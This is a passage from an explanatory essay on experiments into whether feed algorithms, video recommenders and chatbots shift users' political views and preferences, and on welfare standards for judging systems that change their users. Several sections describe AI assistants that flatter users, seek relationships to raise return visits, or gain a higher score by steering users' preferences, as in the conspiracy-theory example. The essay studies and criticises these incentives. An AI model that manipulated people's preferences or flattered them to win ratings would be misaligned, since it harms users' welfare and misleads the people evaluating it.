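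The experiment tested only what happens when a platform takes the algorithm away, and most participants had presumably used it for a long time by then. It may therefore have already influenced their attitudes. Suppose the video service's recommender has permanently raised viewers' crime picks on a test menu from 30% to 45%. If the service turns it off for a random half of viewers, both halves will still pick crime dramas 45% of the time. The experiment will show no difference, although the recommender has shifted preferences by 15 percentage points.

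### A comparison condition that changed mid-study

After the election, Facebook made several temporary emergency changes to its feed algorithm to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the 2023 article did not account for these changes.

Suppose, for example, that 5% of posts in the chronological feed are untrustworthy throughout the study. In the algorithmic feed, the figure is 6% under the normal algorithm and 2% under the emergency version, and each version runs for half the study. The algorithmic feed then averages 4%, so the chronological feed appears to increase exposure to untrustworthy posts by one point. Compared with the normal algorithm, it reduces exposure by one point. Random assignment makes the two groups of users comparable, but it doesn't prevent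 this error because the algorithm still changes during the study.

*Science* published the objection with an editorial and a reply from the original team. According to Courthouse News, the study's independent rapporteur, Michael Wagner, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much. In December 2024, the journal also published a correction to the original article (Guess, 2024).

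The objection is easier to address for exposure than for attitudes, because researchers can calculate exposure separately for the days before and after a change. Attitudes build up over time, so a survey at the end reflects both versions of the algorithm. If the normal version made people more hostile to the other party and the emergency version made them less hostile, the two effects could cancel out. There is no evidence that this happened, but a null result for the whole period can't rule it out. The emergency version may also have affected people with the chronological feed, because friends who saw fewer false claims had fewer to pass on.

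Investigators should therefore ask the platform for a dated list of changes to the algorithm and survey participants every few weeks, so that they have answers from before each change. They should also specify whether the comparison condition is one fixed version of the algorithm or whatever version the platform is running at the time. If it is the latter, the result may not apply to any other period.

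### Turning the algorithm on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people start using the algorithm and what happens when they stop. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned active US users to one of the two for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one.

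The table gives the raw averages at the end of the experiment. The first row is the average share of a participant's top policy priorities that are typical of Republicans, such as immigration, inflation and crime.

| | Chronological throughout | Chronological, then algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Algorithmic, then chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
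| Consider the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

In each row, the group that stayed on the chronological feed differs from the other three, which are similar to each other. Turning the algorithm on raised the first three figures by 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7), 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2) and 7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0). Turning it off changed them by one point or less.

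Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policies and current events into one index. Turning the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations (SD) in the conservative direction, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.21. That would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Turning the algorithm off moved the index 0.02 SD in the same direction.

The asymmetry needs its own test, because two effects don't necessarily differ when only one is statistically significant. If turning the algorithm off undid the effect of turning it on, the two estimates would add up to zero. They add up to 0.14 SD, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.24 by a rough calculation from the published figures, so the asymmetry is probably real. A small sample doesn't explain it, because the comparison with the non-significant result had about three times as many participants.

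The same calculation is less conclusive for engagement, which rose by 0.14 SD when the algorithm was on and fell by 0.06 SD when it was off. The two changes sum to about 0.08 SD, but the interval (−0.04 to 0.21) includes zero, so the effect on behaviour may well be reversible.

Participants in every group ranked the same policy areas, and this ranking comes closer to measuring a preference than the other questions do. But someone may rank crime higher because she has read that it is rising, which is a change in belief. Answers to the questions about Trump and Ukraine also depend on both beliefs and values.

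### Does following explain the asymmetry?

The researchers propose that the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts. People still see posts from those accounts when they return to the chronological feed, so their views don't change back.

Data on followed accounts partly support this. Among people who started on the chronological feed, turning the algorithm on raised the share who followed a conservative account by 3.7 percentage points (0.5 to 7.0). As a result, their chronological feeds would have shown 60% more posts from conservative accounts. Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on whom people followed.

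The paper claims that continued following helps to explain the asymmetry. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, states that it "explains the asymmetry", but the paper's weaker claim is better supported because nobody randomised whom people followed. The algorithm's posts may have changed people's views, which then led them to follow like-minded accounts, and the new views might have lasted even without those accounts.

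The number of new followers also seems too small to explain the lasting difference in views. If only the extra 3.7% of people who followed a conservative account still had different views, each of them would have to be more than 3 SD more conservative than before to keep the group's average 0.12 SD higher, which is hardly plausible. This calculation is rough, because people who already followed such accounts may have added more of them and only about half of participants shared their account names, but it suggests that something else contributes to the difference.

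Selection is another possible explanation, because the researchers didn't randomise which feed people had used before the study. Those on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were older and more educated on average, and used X more often. Weighting the groups to match on such characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may differ in ways they didn't measure, such as a desire for control. The algorithmic feed was also the default, so many chronological users had probably tried it before.

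It is again hard to separate a change in people from a change in what they see. A follow-up experiment could do this by randomly assigning the algorithm to some new users for several months, then giving everyone a chronological feed and hiding the accounts followed during those months from a random half of each group. If the difference in views between the original groups disappeared only where those accounts were hidden, the accounts people had followed would explain why the difference had lasted.

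The findings may also explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram, where the researchers could only turn the algorithm off. But they don't prove that those platforms' algorithms had earlier changed anyone's views, since X had a different algorithm and different content.

### Demoting hostile posts

An algorithmic feed differs from a chronological one in many ways. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only how prominently X showed certain hostile political posts. The figures here come from the preprint, and *Science* published a later version in 2025.

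Both experiments used a browser extension, like the search experiment described earlier. A language model scored each political post for eight features, such as hostility toward the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four of them. In one experiment, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed, which reduced participants' exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it added flagged posts that matched the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. All participants saw their normal feeds for three days before the seven days of changes, and control participants kept their normal feeds throughout. Across the two experiments, 1,256 people completed all ten days in the summer of 2024.

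The main outcome was how warmly people felt toward supporters of the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. In a survey after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who had seen more were 2.48 degrees cooler than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Because feelings moved in opposite directions in the two groups, it is more credible that the hostile posts were responsible. But both intervals run from near zero to more than four degrees, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

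Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of these effects to about three years of change in American polarisation. But the effect of a week-long treatment may fade within days, while the national trend has lasted for years. The researchers surveyed participants soon after the treatment ended, so the results can't show how long the effect lasts. A survey a month later would have tested this.

Short surveys inside the feed also measured emotions. People whose feeds had fewer hostile posts reported less anger, by 5 points out of 100 (2.4 to 7.7), but the survey after the experiment showed no significant effect on emotions. The researchers infer that the emotional effects were probably short-lived. However, the later survey asked how often people had felt these emotions while reading social media over the past week, which should have included the angry moments. It also used a coarser five-point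 scale, so it may have missed the effects.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found similar immediate reactions to Twitter's own algorithm. Tweets the algorithm selected made readers feel worse about the other side (−0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD) than tweets from a chronological feed did. Because these are reactions to particular tweets, they don't show a lasting change in readers.

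### One session of slanted recommendations

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, studied video recommendations. They built a site that resembled YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Across four experiments, 8,883 people took part in sessions that averaged 23 minutes.

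In the first three experiments, participants watched an initial video and then chose up to four more, each from four options the site offered. For one group, three options agreed politically with the video just watched and one disagreed. The comparison group got two of each. People with strong views always started with a video from their own side, while moderates got one at random.

The slanted menus raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals watched by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. But choosing at random from those menus would also have moved the share by about 12 points, so neither shift is evidence that tastes changed. With slanted menus, one group of moderates spent 7.3 minutes more on the site, and another spent 4.9 minutes less.

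The recommendations barely changed attitudes, which the researchers measured on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) about a week before the session and immediately afterwards. Most effects were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 points more conservative and moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 points more conservative.

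In the fourth experiment, participants could not choose their videos. Some saw increasingly extreme videos about the minimum wage, while others saw videos that stayed equally extreme. The increase had no detectable effect on attitudes. But moderates who saw conservative videos ended up more conservative than those who saw liberal ones. The survey could therefore detect a change in attitudes after a single session, which makes the null results more informative.

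The site didn't personalise its recommendations based on a viewer's history, and every viewer could choose only from videos on one topic. The experiments therefore test the effect of a slanted selection of videos, not the effect of a recommender that learns over months what keeps a particular person watching.

### What a null result rules out

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on how often people reshared posts. In the experiment that added hostile posts, the resharing rate was 0.52% in the control group and about twice as high, 1.07%, in the treatment group. A non-significant result can be compatible with a large effect as well as with none, so this one is weak evidence that hostile posts leave resharing unchanged.

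A confidence interval shows which effects a study rules out. In Liu and colleagues' gun-control experiment, the upper limit for conservatives was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they explain is equivalent to 16% of people moving one step on each of the survey's five-point questions. This result rules out an important effect of the session for someone who considers only larger effects important, but not for someone who cares about an effect of 0.02. Investigators should therefore state the smallest effect that matters to them before they see the results, and claim a meaningful null result only if the whole interval lies below it.

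The interval also applies only to the exposure the study tested. Suppose one daily session shifts attitudes by 0.002, a twentieth of that upper limit. If the shifts add up, people will have moved by 0.1 after 50 days, but if half of any shift fades within a week, the total will level off at about 0.02. A single-session experiment can't distinguish these cases, because a shift of 0.002 is too small for it to detect.

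To detect smaller effects, it makes more sense to increase the exposure and follow fewer people for several months than to recruit more people. Liu and colleagues' first three experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. Detecting an effect of 0.002 would take at least a hundred times as many participants, and the researchers already had trouble finding enough people for such a long task. Liu and colleagues cite one longer experiment, with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

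An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If 2% of viewers moved halfway across the scale and nobody else changed, the average would shift by only 0.01. Liu and colleagues looked for differences by age, education, political interest and YouTube use and found none, but they acknowledge that their samples could have missed a small, highly susceptible group. Investigators who suspect a particular group is vulnerable need to recruit enough of its members to study them separately.

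The experiment on X had a more informative null result. The interval for the effect of turning the algorithm off runs from about −0.03 to 0.06 SD, by a rough calculation from the published figures. This rules out a full reversal of the 0.12 SD shift within seven weeks. It doesn't rule out a slower reversal or show whether the algorithm had changed these users.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

People can talk with an AI assistant for weeks before they rate it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks, or about 11 per person per day. The study examined loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, which it scored from 1 to 5, and collected data on how people perceived the chatbot.

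These outcomes can reveal harm that satisfaction ratings miss, since someone may be very satisfied with an assistant that she can't do without. But they don't show whether four weeks of use changed how she would rate a given answer.

According to the paper, the effects of chatbots can also depend on why people use them, for example to cope with loneliness or to replace support from other people. Lonely people may therefore use a chatbot more from the start, so the effect of heavy use is hard to isolate unless researchers also randomise the amount of use, for example by setting different daily limits.

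### Changed ratings or a preference at first sight

People may rate a flattering assistant higher because they already enjoy flattery, in which case the assistant hasn't changed their preferences. Or weeks of flattery may change the standard by which they judge all assistants. A single session can reveal an existing preference for flattery, but a short experiment can't establish whether weeks of it change that standard.

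To separate the two, researchers can randomly assign people to use a flattering or a candid assistant for four weeks. Afterwards, each participant describes a similar personal problem to both assistants, which are unlabelled and presented in random order, and rates each one out of five stars. The problem has to be the participant's own, since an answer that flatters somebody else may not appeal to them. The table shows invented results.

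| Assistant used for four weeks | Rating of the flattering assistant | Rating of the candid assistant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 4.2 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Flattering | 4.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

People who used the candid assistant for four weeks still rate the flattering one 0.4 stars higher, so flattery has some appeal without long exposure to it. Among people who used the flattering assistant for four weeks, the gap is 1.0 stars. The induced shift, relative to four weeks with the candid assistant, is therefore 0.6 stars.

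A company that asks people only about the assistant they have been using would miss this. It would compare 4.2 stars with 3.8 and find a gap of 0.4, the same as if nobody's preferences had changed. If it later replaced the flattering assistant with the candid one, its existing users would rate the new assistant 3.2, although people without four weeks of flattery would have given it 3.8. The company might then conclude that candour makes the assistant worse and go back to the flattering one.

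The test compares gaps, so it isn't affected if people become stricter or more generous with all their ratings. It also has to allow for changes in belief. After weeks of praise, someone may rate a critical answer lower because she now believes she is usually right, not because she now dislikes criticism. To tell these apart, researchers can ask her who is at fault in her problem before she sees any answer. They can also ask how much she would value a critical answer if an independent expert had confirmed it was correct.

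A study as large as the four-week chatbot experiment could detect a shift like the one in the table, but not a subtle one. With about 490 people per group and a standard deviation of 1.2 stars in people's gaps, the smallest shift it could reliably detect is about 0.2 stars, by the rule of thumb. Detecting a shift of 0.1 stars would take about 2,300 people per group.

### Wanting an assistant and liking it

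Companies also judge assistants by how often people return. Return visits reflect how much people want to use an assistant, which may differ from how much they like using it. An assistant designed to seek a relationship, for example by telling users that it has missed them, could make people want to use it more without making them like using it more.

Suppose people with a relationship-seeking assistant start three conversations a week at first and five after a month, while their average enjoyment of a conversation falls from 4.2 stars to 3.6. People with a neutral assistant start three a week throughout, and their enjoyment falls only from 4.0 to 3.9. After a month, the relationship-seeking assistant would be used more but enjoyed less than the neutral one.

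Enjoyment may have fallen because people started using the assistant for duller tasks, such as tax forms. Researchers can check this by giving everyone the same conversation task at the beginning and end of the month. Before the task, they ask participants how much they want to do it, or offer them a small payment to skip it. Afterwards, they ask how much participants enjoyed it. If participants want to do the task more at the end of the month but enjoy it less, a change in the mix of tasks can't be the reason.

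An experiment on X's feed provides a weak parallel. Turning the algorithm on increased engagement, but Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on self-reported well-being. Their estimate is slightly negative, and its interval excludes an improvement of more than about 0.04 SD. Well-being depends on much more than a feed, so this result doesn't show that users enjoyed the feed any less.

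## Scoring a system whose users have changed

Detecting a preference shift doesn't show which of two systems is better. Suppose the video service randomly assigns viewers to recommender A, recommender B or the old recommender for six months. Each group then tries both A and B and rates each out of ten. The table gives invented averages.

| Judges | Rating of A | Rating of B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
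| Users of A | 8 | 6 | A by 2 |
| Users of B | 5 | 7 | B by 2 |
| Users of neither | 6 | 6.5 | B by 0.5 |

A standard A/B test asks people only about the system they have been using. It compares 8 with 7 and picks A. But B's users prefer B as strongly as A's users prefer A, and people who have used neither lean toward B. A's one-point lead has three parts:

8 − 7 = (6 − 6.5) + (8 − 6) − (7 − 6.5) = −0.5 + 2 − 0.5

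The first bracket compares the systems as newcomers see them. The other two show how much each system raised its own users' opinion of it, which was 2 points for A and half a point for B. A therefore scores higher only because it raised its users' opinion more. This may be because viewers need time to appreciate A or because A is better at making people want whatever it offers, and the standard test gives A the same score either way.

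### Letting every group judge both systems

Investigators can get such a table by extending the earlier test of flattering and candid assistants with a group that has used neither system:

1. Randomly assign people to A, B or the comparison condition for long enough that their preferences could shift.
2. Let everyone, including those who have quit, briefly try both systems, unlabelled and in random order. Both should use frozen histories from before the experiment, so that A has no advantage with its own users.
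3. Ask for a rating of each system and a direct choice between them.
4. Check that the groups use the rating scale alike, with the descriptions of imaginary viewers introduced earlier.
5. Report the gap between A and B in each group, with its confidence interval, and whether A or B wins in all of them.

Estimating the gaps takes relatively few people because each person rates both systems. If individual gaps have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, about 8 × 2.5² ÷ 0.5² = 200 people are enough to detect the half-point gap among people who use neither system. If the interval for a gap includes zero, the result doesn't show whether the groups prefer the same system or opposite ones.

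If every group rates one system highest, the company can usually choose it without deciding whose preferences count. It should also have people rate the old recommender, since both new ones may be worse. And it should check how high the ratings are, because a system can win with every group and still leave its users worse off. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) describes a similar case, in which someone values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. After becoming a parent, the same person values the two lives at 12 and 8. This person prefers parenthood both before and after, but would probably have done better to stay childless, with a life they valued at 120 and slight regret about not having children.

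A recommender could do the same by making its users bored with everything. Suppose recommender A's users rate A 4 and B 3, while recommender B's users rate A 8 and B 7. Both groups prefer A, but A's users are less satisfied than B's. The scale check matters most here, because stricter rating alone could explain the lower scores.

If the two groups of users prefer different systems, investigators should first repeat the comparison with a longer trial, since A's users may have disliked B only because its menus were unfamiliar. If the groups still disagree, the company should publish each group's result instead of a single score, and it may be able to offer both systems and let people choose. If it can keep only one, it has to decide whose ratings count, which it can't do by collecting more ratings.

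### Earlier, later or undisturbed preferences

One popular standard for steering people's choices is that it should make them better off "as judged by themselves". *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) describes a case where this standard gives no unique answer. Mary prefers whichever health insurance plan is her default, whether it is a cheap plan with limited cover or an expensive, comprehensive one. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) finds the same indeterminacy in life-changing decisions, where people may be happy whichever way they choose.

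If a system is scored on people's earlier preferences, it can't raise its score by changing what they prefer. For the video service, this would mean letting viewers compare A and B before the six months begin. But this standard also ignores the changes people sometimes make for good reasons. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user who approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* similarly argues that a system tied to a population's past preferences fits that population less and less as society changes.

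Scoring a system by its users' earlier preferences doesn't remove its incentive to change the users. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes.

One argument for using later preferences is that they are better informed. After six months with A, its users know things that a newcomer can't. But A has also helped to shape the preferences it would be scored by. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this problem with Bob, who at first doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Scored by his preferences at the time, the first exposure counts as −100 and each later one as +100. The total becomes positive at the third exposure, so from then on a system scored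 this way gains by converting him. If only his final preferences counted, it would gain even sooner. Carroll and colleagues compare scoring by final preferences to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, in which people judge answers after reading them, when flattery may already have swayed them.

A third option is to use the preferences people would have had without the system, which the group that used neither recommender approximates. Some of the forecasting distances described earlier rest on the same idea. This standard allows for changes that would have happened anyway but gives the system no credit for changes it caused, including improvements. Someone who learns Italian with an AI tutor may come to love Italian novels, but those novels may be worth little by the preferences she would have had without the tutor. In the table, this standard favours B by half a point, but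 the result could depend on the comparison group, since people who had no video service at all might prefer A.

### Reflection and agreement

When people's preferences conflict, it seems natural to ask which ones they want to have. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* argues that these second-order preferences are useful evidence about welfare because they show what people identify with and who they want to become. Sunstein gives the example of Ted, who smokes, wishes he didn't, quits after seeing graphic warnings on the packet, and is glad he did. In Sunstein's informal online survey of about 200 people, 70% said they had some problem with self-control, which suggests that such conflicts are common. Under this standard, the video service would be scored by the preferences of the viewer who wants to be someone who goes to bed on time.

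However, people reflect with the values they have now, which the system may also have changed. Sunstein recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero sincerely loves Big Brother. Appealing to ideal reflection doesn't avoid the difficulty, because people disagree about what is ideal. Pettigrew considers someone deciding whether to raise her monthly pension contributions from £140 to £200. If she cares little about her life in old age, her view of the increase after ideal reflection depends on whether such reflection would remove that attitude. Theorists disagree about whether the attitude is irrational.

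A more cautious approach accepts only the rankings on which all judges agree. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) develops such a criterion for people whose choices are inconsistent. Roughly, x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. The criterion never contradicts a person's choices, and under weak assumptions it can't produce a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. If we treat each history of exposure as another circumstance in which people choose, the criterion doesn't rank A and B in the table.

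Carroll and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI systems, which they call unambiguous desirability. A system passes if its expected value is at least as high as that of doing nothing, by every set of preferences the person could come to have:

EU_θ(system) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ

Here θ is one such set of preferences, and EU_θ is the expected value according to those preferences. Among the systems that pass the test, the paper recommends choosing one for which no other passing system scores higher by some preferences and at least as high by all the others. This rule is appealing because no version of the person would have preferred to do without the system. But often the only option that passes is doing nothing, as in Bob's case, so a single fanatical version of a person could veto a system that every other version wants. Agreement among the versions isn't always enough either,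 since the unhappy parent preferred parenthood both before and after having children.

### Averaging over past and future selves

Pettigrew handles that case with a weighted average. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes a person as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values, and the present self decides on behalf of them all. If the present self counts for three-quarters and the future self for one-quarter, the unhappy parent's average for parenthood is 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99. Staying childless scores 120, because the person's values don't change, so it is the better choice.

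For a newcomer to the video service, the same weights give:

- A: 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 8 = 6.5
- B: 0.75 × 6.5 + 0.25 × 7 = 6.625

B wins narrowly, but with equal weights A wins by 7 to 6.75. A overtakes B when the present self's weight falls below two-thirds, and the ratings don't determine the right weight. Pettigrew argues that people must give each of their selves some weight, unless that self's values are morally abhorrent, but otherwise leaves them considerable freedom in choosing the weights.

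*A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) treats the weight as a personal trait called mindset flexibility. People choose which worldview to adopt, and they judge the consequences by both their current worldview and the new one. The theory explains how people form preferences and doesn't specify which weights a company should use. But if the trait varies between people, two newcomers who give the same ratings could reasonably choose different recommenders.

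Another weakness of averages is that strong feelings can dominate them. Pettigrew also describes a happy parent, who at first values a childless life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting a child. He initially says that a government nudge toward adoption seems illegitimate in this case. Yet the nudge passes his weighted test, by 38 to 12, and would fail only if the present self had a weight of about 97% or more. The same arithmetic could justify almost any change a recommender made to viewers' tastes, provided it turned reluctant viewers into devoted fans.

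### Comparing steps instead of end points

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker has worked on this problem since 1971. *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2005) considers the pattern in the table, in which people used to x prefer x and people used to y prefer y. He doubts that anyone can compare x and y directly, so he asks whether a person could get from one to the other through a series of changes, each of which she welcomes given her preferences at the time. He calls such a series an improvement path.

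Suppose the service builds a recommender M, which mixes A and B. A's users rate M 8.5 and A 8, so they welcome the move to M. After some months with M, they rate B 8.5 and M 8, so they also welcome the move to B. B's users rate M 6 and B 7, so they don't want to go back to M. There is an improvement path from A to B, and B counts as better, even though A's users initially rated B two points below A.

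This works only if improvement paths can't go in circles. Viewers who like change for its own sake might move from crime to comedy to documentaries and back to crime, and welcome every step. Preferences are adaptive if people value what they have more highly than they would if they were used to something else. Von Weizsäcker proves that, under some technical conditions, adaptive preferences rule out such circles and allow all options to be ranked by improvement paths. In a 2013 draft, he goes further and claims that welfare economics with changing preferences is possible only if preferences are adaptive. The table fits the adaptive pattern, since each recommender's users favour it more than newcomers do.

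The method's main weakness is that it counts gradual steering as acceptable. A recommender could lead viewers, in small steps that they would each welcome, somewhere they would refuse to go directly.

### How the change came about

All these standards are based on what people prefer and when they prefer it. Carroll and colleagues show why that may not be enough. If we replace the conspiracy theories in Bob's case with exercise, which he dislikes until he does it regularly, the numbers can stay the same. Most people would object to the first change and many would welcome the second, so we can't determine which influence is acceptable from the numbers alone.

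This is the best argument for judging the process by which values change. Kanwal and Tran want people's values to develop coherently, with good information and protection from manipulation, in ways that people endorse on reflection and that leave them better able to act under uncertainty. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which studies changes in people's moral judgements, similarly distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes. A later judgement has a stronger claim to count if the person has considered the relevant information than if she has stopped paying attention to it.

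But people disagree about what counts as manipulation, just as they disagree about ideal reflection. A fair process can also end badly, as when someone makes a well-informed choice and is miserable afterwards. And if A and B both change people in acceptable ways, we can't use the standard to decide which is better.

### Telling welcome learning from harm

A large shift in preferences can still be good for users. Sunstein describes Jonathan, who liked phoning while driving until vivid warnings convinced him that it was too dangerous. The warnings were true, and he is glad he stopped. Investigators can check in several ways whether something similar happened to A's users.

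Evaluators can give a random half of the people who have used neither recommender the information that A's users have picked up, such as which unfamiliar series are worth watching. Suppose this raises their rating of A from 6 to 7.5 and leaves their rating of B at 6.5. They preferred B by 0.5 points and now prefer A by 1. A's users prefer A by 2 points, so information accounts for 1.5 of the 2.5 points separating them from newcomers. This follows Sunstein's suggestion to look at what informed people choose when they have to choose actively.

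Investigators can also tell A's users how the recommender changed their viewing, for instance by showing them more crime dramas each week, and then ask whether they are glad of the change. Pettigrew points out that someone may be glad of a choice but not of having been steered into it, so investigators need to ask about each separately. If most users approve until they learn what happened, their earlier approval is weak evidence that the change was good for them.

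Some harms don't show up in any rating of A or B. Sunstein also suggests measuring welfare directly, which here could include sleep, spending, mood and time with friends. If A's users sleep 40 minutes less than the other groups and say they are tired, their rating of 8 out of 10 doesn't offset that harm.

The hardest cases are changes that people would have refused beforehand but approve of afterwards, and that involve no false beliefs or measurable harm. The standards above give different results for these cases. A company that has to act can at least offer a choice before the change happens, by telling new users how six months with A tends to change people's viewing and letting them start with B instead.
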